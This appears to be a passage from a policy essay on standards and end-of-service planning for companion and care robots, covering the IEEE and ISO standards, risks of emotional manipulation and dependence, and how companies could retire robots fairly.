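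IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) applies to general-purpose AI products that companies market as companions, assistants and the like. A care robot that talked through a large language model would probably qualify, but a doll with only scripted lines might not. McStay admits that the standard will have little effect until regulators refer to it in codes of practice, purchasing requirements or compliance guidance. Purchasing requirements may be the quickest route for care robots, since public agencies and nonprofits already buy many of them. A health department could refuse to buy robots from any company that trained them to increase renewals.

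ISO 13482 deals with a different kind of danger from emotional manipulation. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servants, robots that assist people physically and robots that carry people. In June 2026, its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. ISO's summary of the draft mentions physical contact with people and functional safety, which means that safety-related controls work properly. A robot could meet such requirements and still manipulate its owner's emotions, for example by telling her every morning that it would miss her.

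New standards for humanoids may not fill this gap soon. Prather and Keller list emotional dependence among the top risks of humanoids that support older and disabled people. They recommend new standards for care robots, but their report is not itself a standard. When the study group asked people about safety, respondents wrote mostly about physical harm, which the report calls a blind spot. The report gives priority to stability, because a humanoid that weighs more than 60 kilograms can fall on someone. This order is sensible for preventing injuries, but it could delay work on emotional behaviour.

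It also describes proposals from the interviews to measure users' trust in real time and to make robots' licences renewable. These measures could help a regulator notice when people stopped trusting a robot for good reason. But if a company had to keep trust high to keep its licence, trust would become another proxy, and the company might train its robots to seem trustworthy.

### When the service ends

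Andriella and colleagues treat the end of a robot's life as one of the six stages that designers should plan for. The most important precaution is probably to replace what the robot does before anyone takes it away. If the woman in the hypothetical case already had a separate tablet reminder and someone to call in an emergency, she would lose only the robot's company, though that would still be hard. A company that was closing could also warn her carers and arrange for someone to visit her on the day it collected the robot. Van Maris and colleagues gave their participants a photograph of themselves with Pepper, which a company could do easily and cheaply.

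A robot that works offline would remain usable if the company failed. Reminders, alarms and simple conversation could run on the robot itself, though a small language model would be a duller companion and an offline robot would get no security updates. After the children's robot Moxie was shut down, owners needed some technical skill to use the replacement software. A company could avoid this by preparing an offline version before launch and leaving a copy with an independent organisation. Winfield and Winkle recommend replaceable parts and a published repair manual, so that local workshops can fix most faults. A lease would also have to let the customer keep the robot or buy it cheaply if the company closed.

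The owner should decide what happens to the robot's memories. She might want a copy of the stories she has told it, or want the company to delete everything. The company should erase her data from the robot before leasing it to anyone else. Deleting her records would not remove what the fleet's software has already learned from them, so she would need to know this before agreeing to share them.

Even an accurate notice that service is ending, such as "Your companion will be switched off in 30 days", may frighten a customer into renewing. The notice should explain the practical arrangements and use the same wording for everyone, however likely they are to pay. A company could also exploit a lapsed customer's attachment by keeping the robot's memories and charging her to restore them, even if the robot never displayed sadness.
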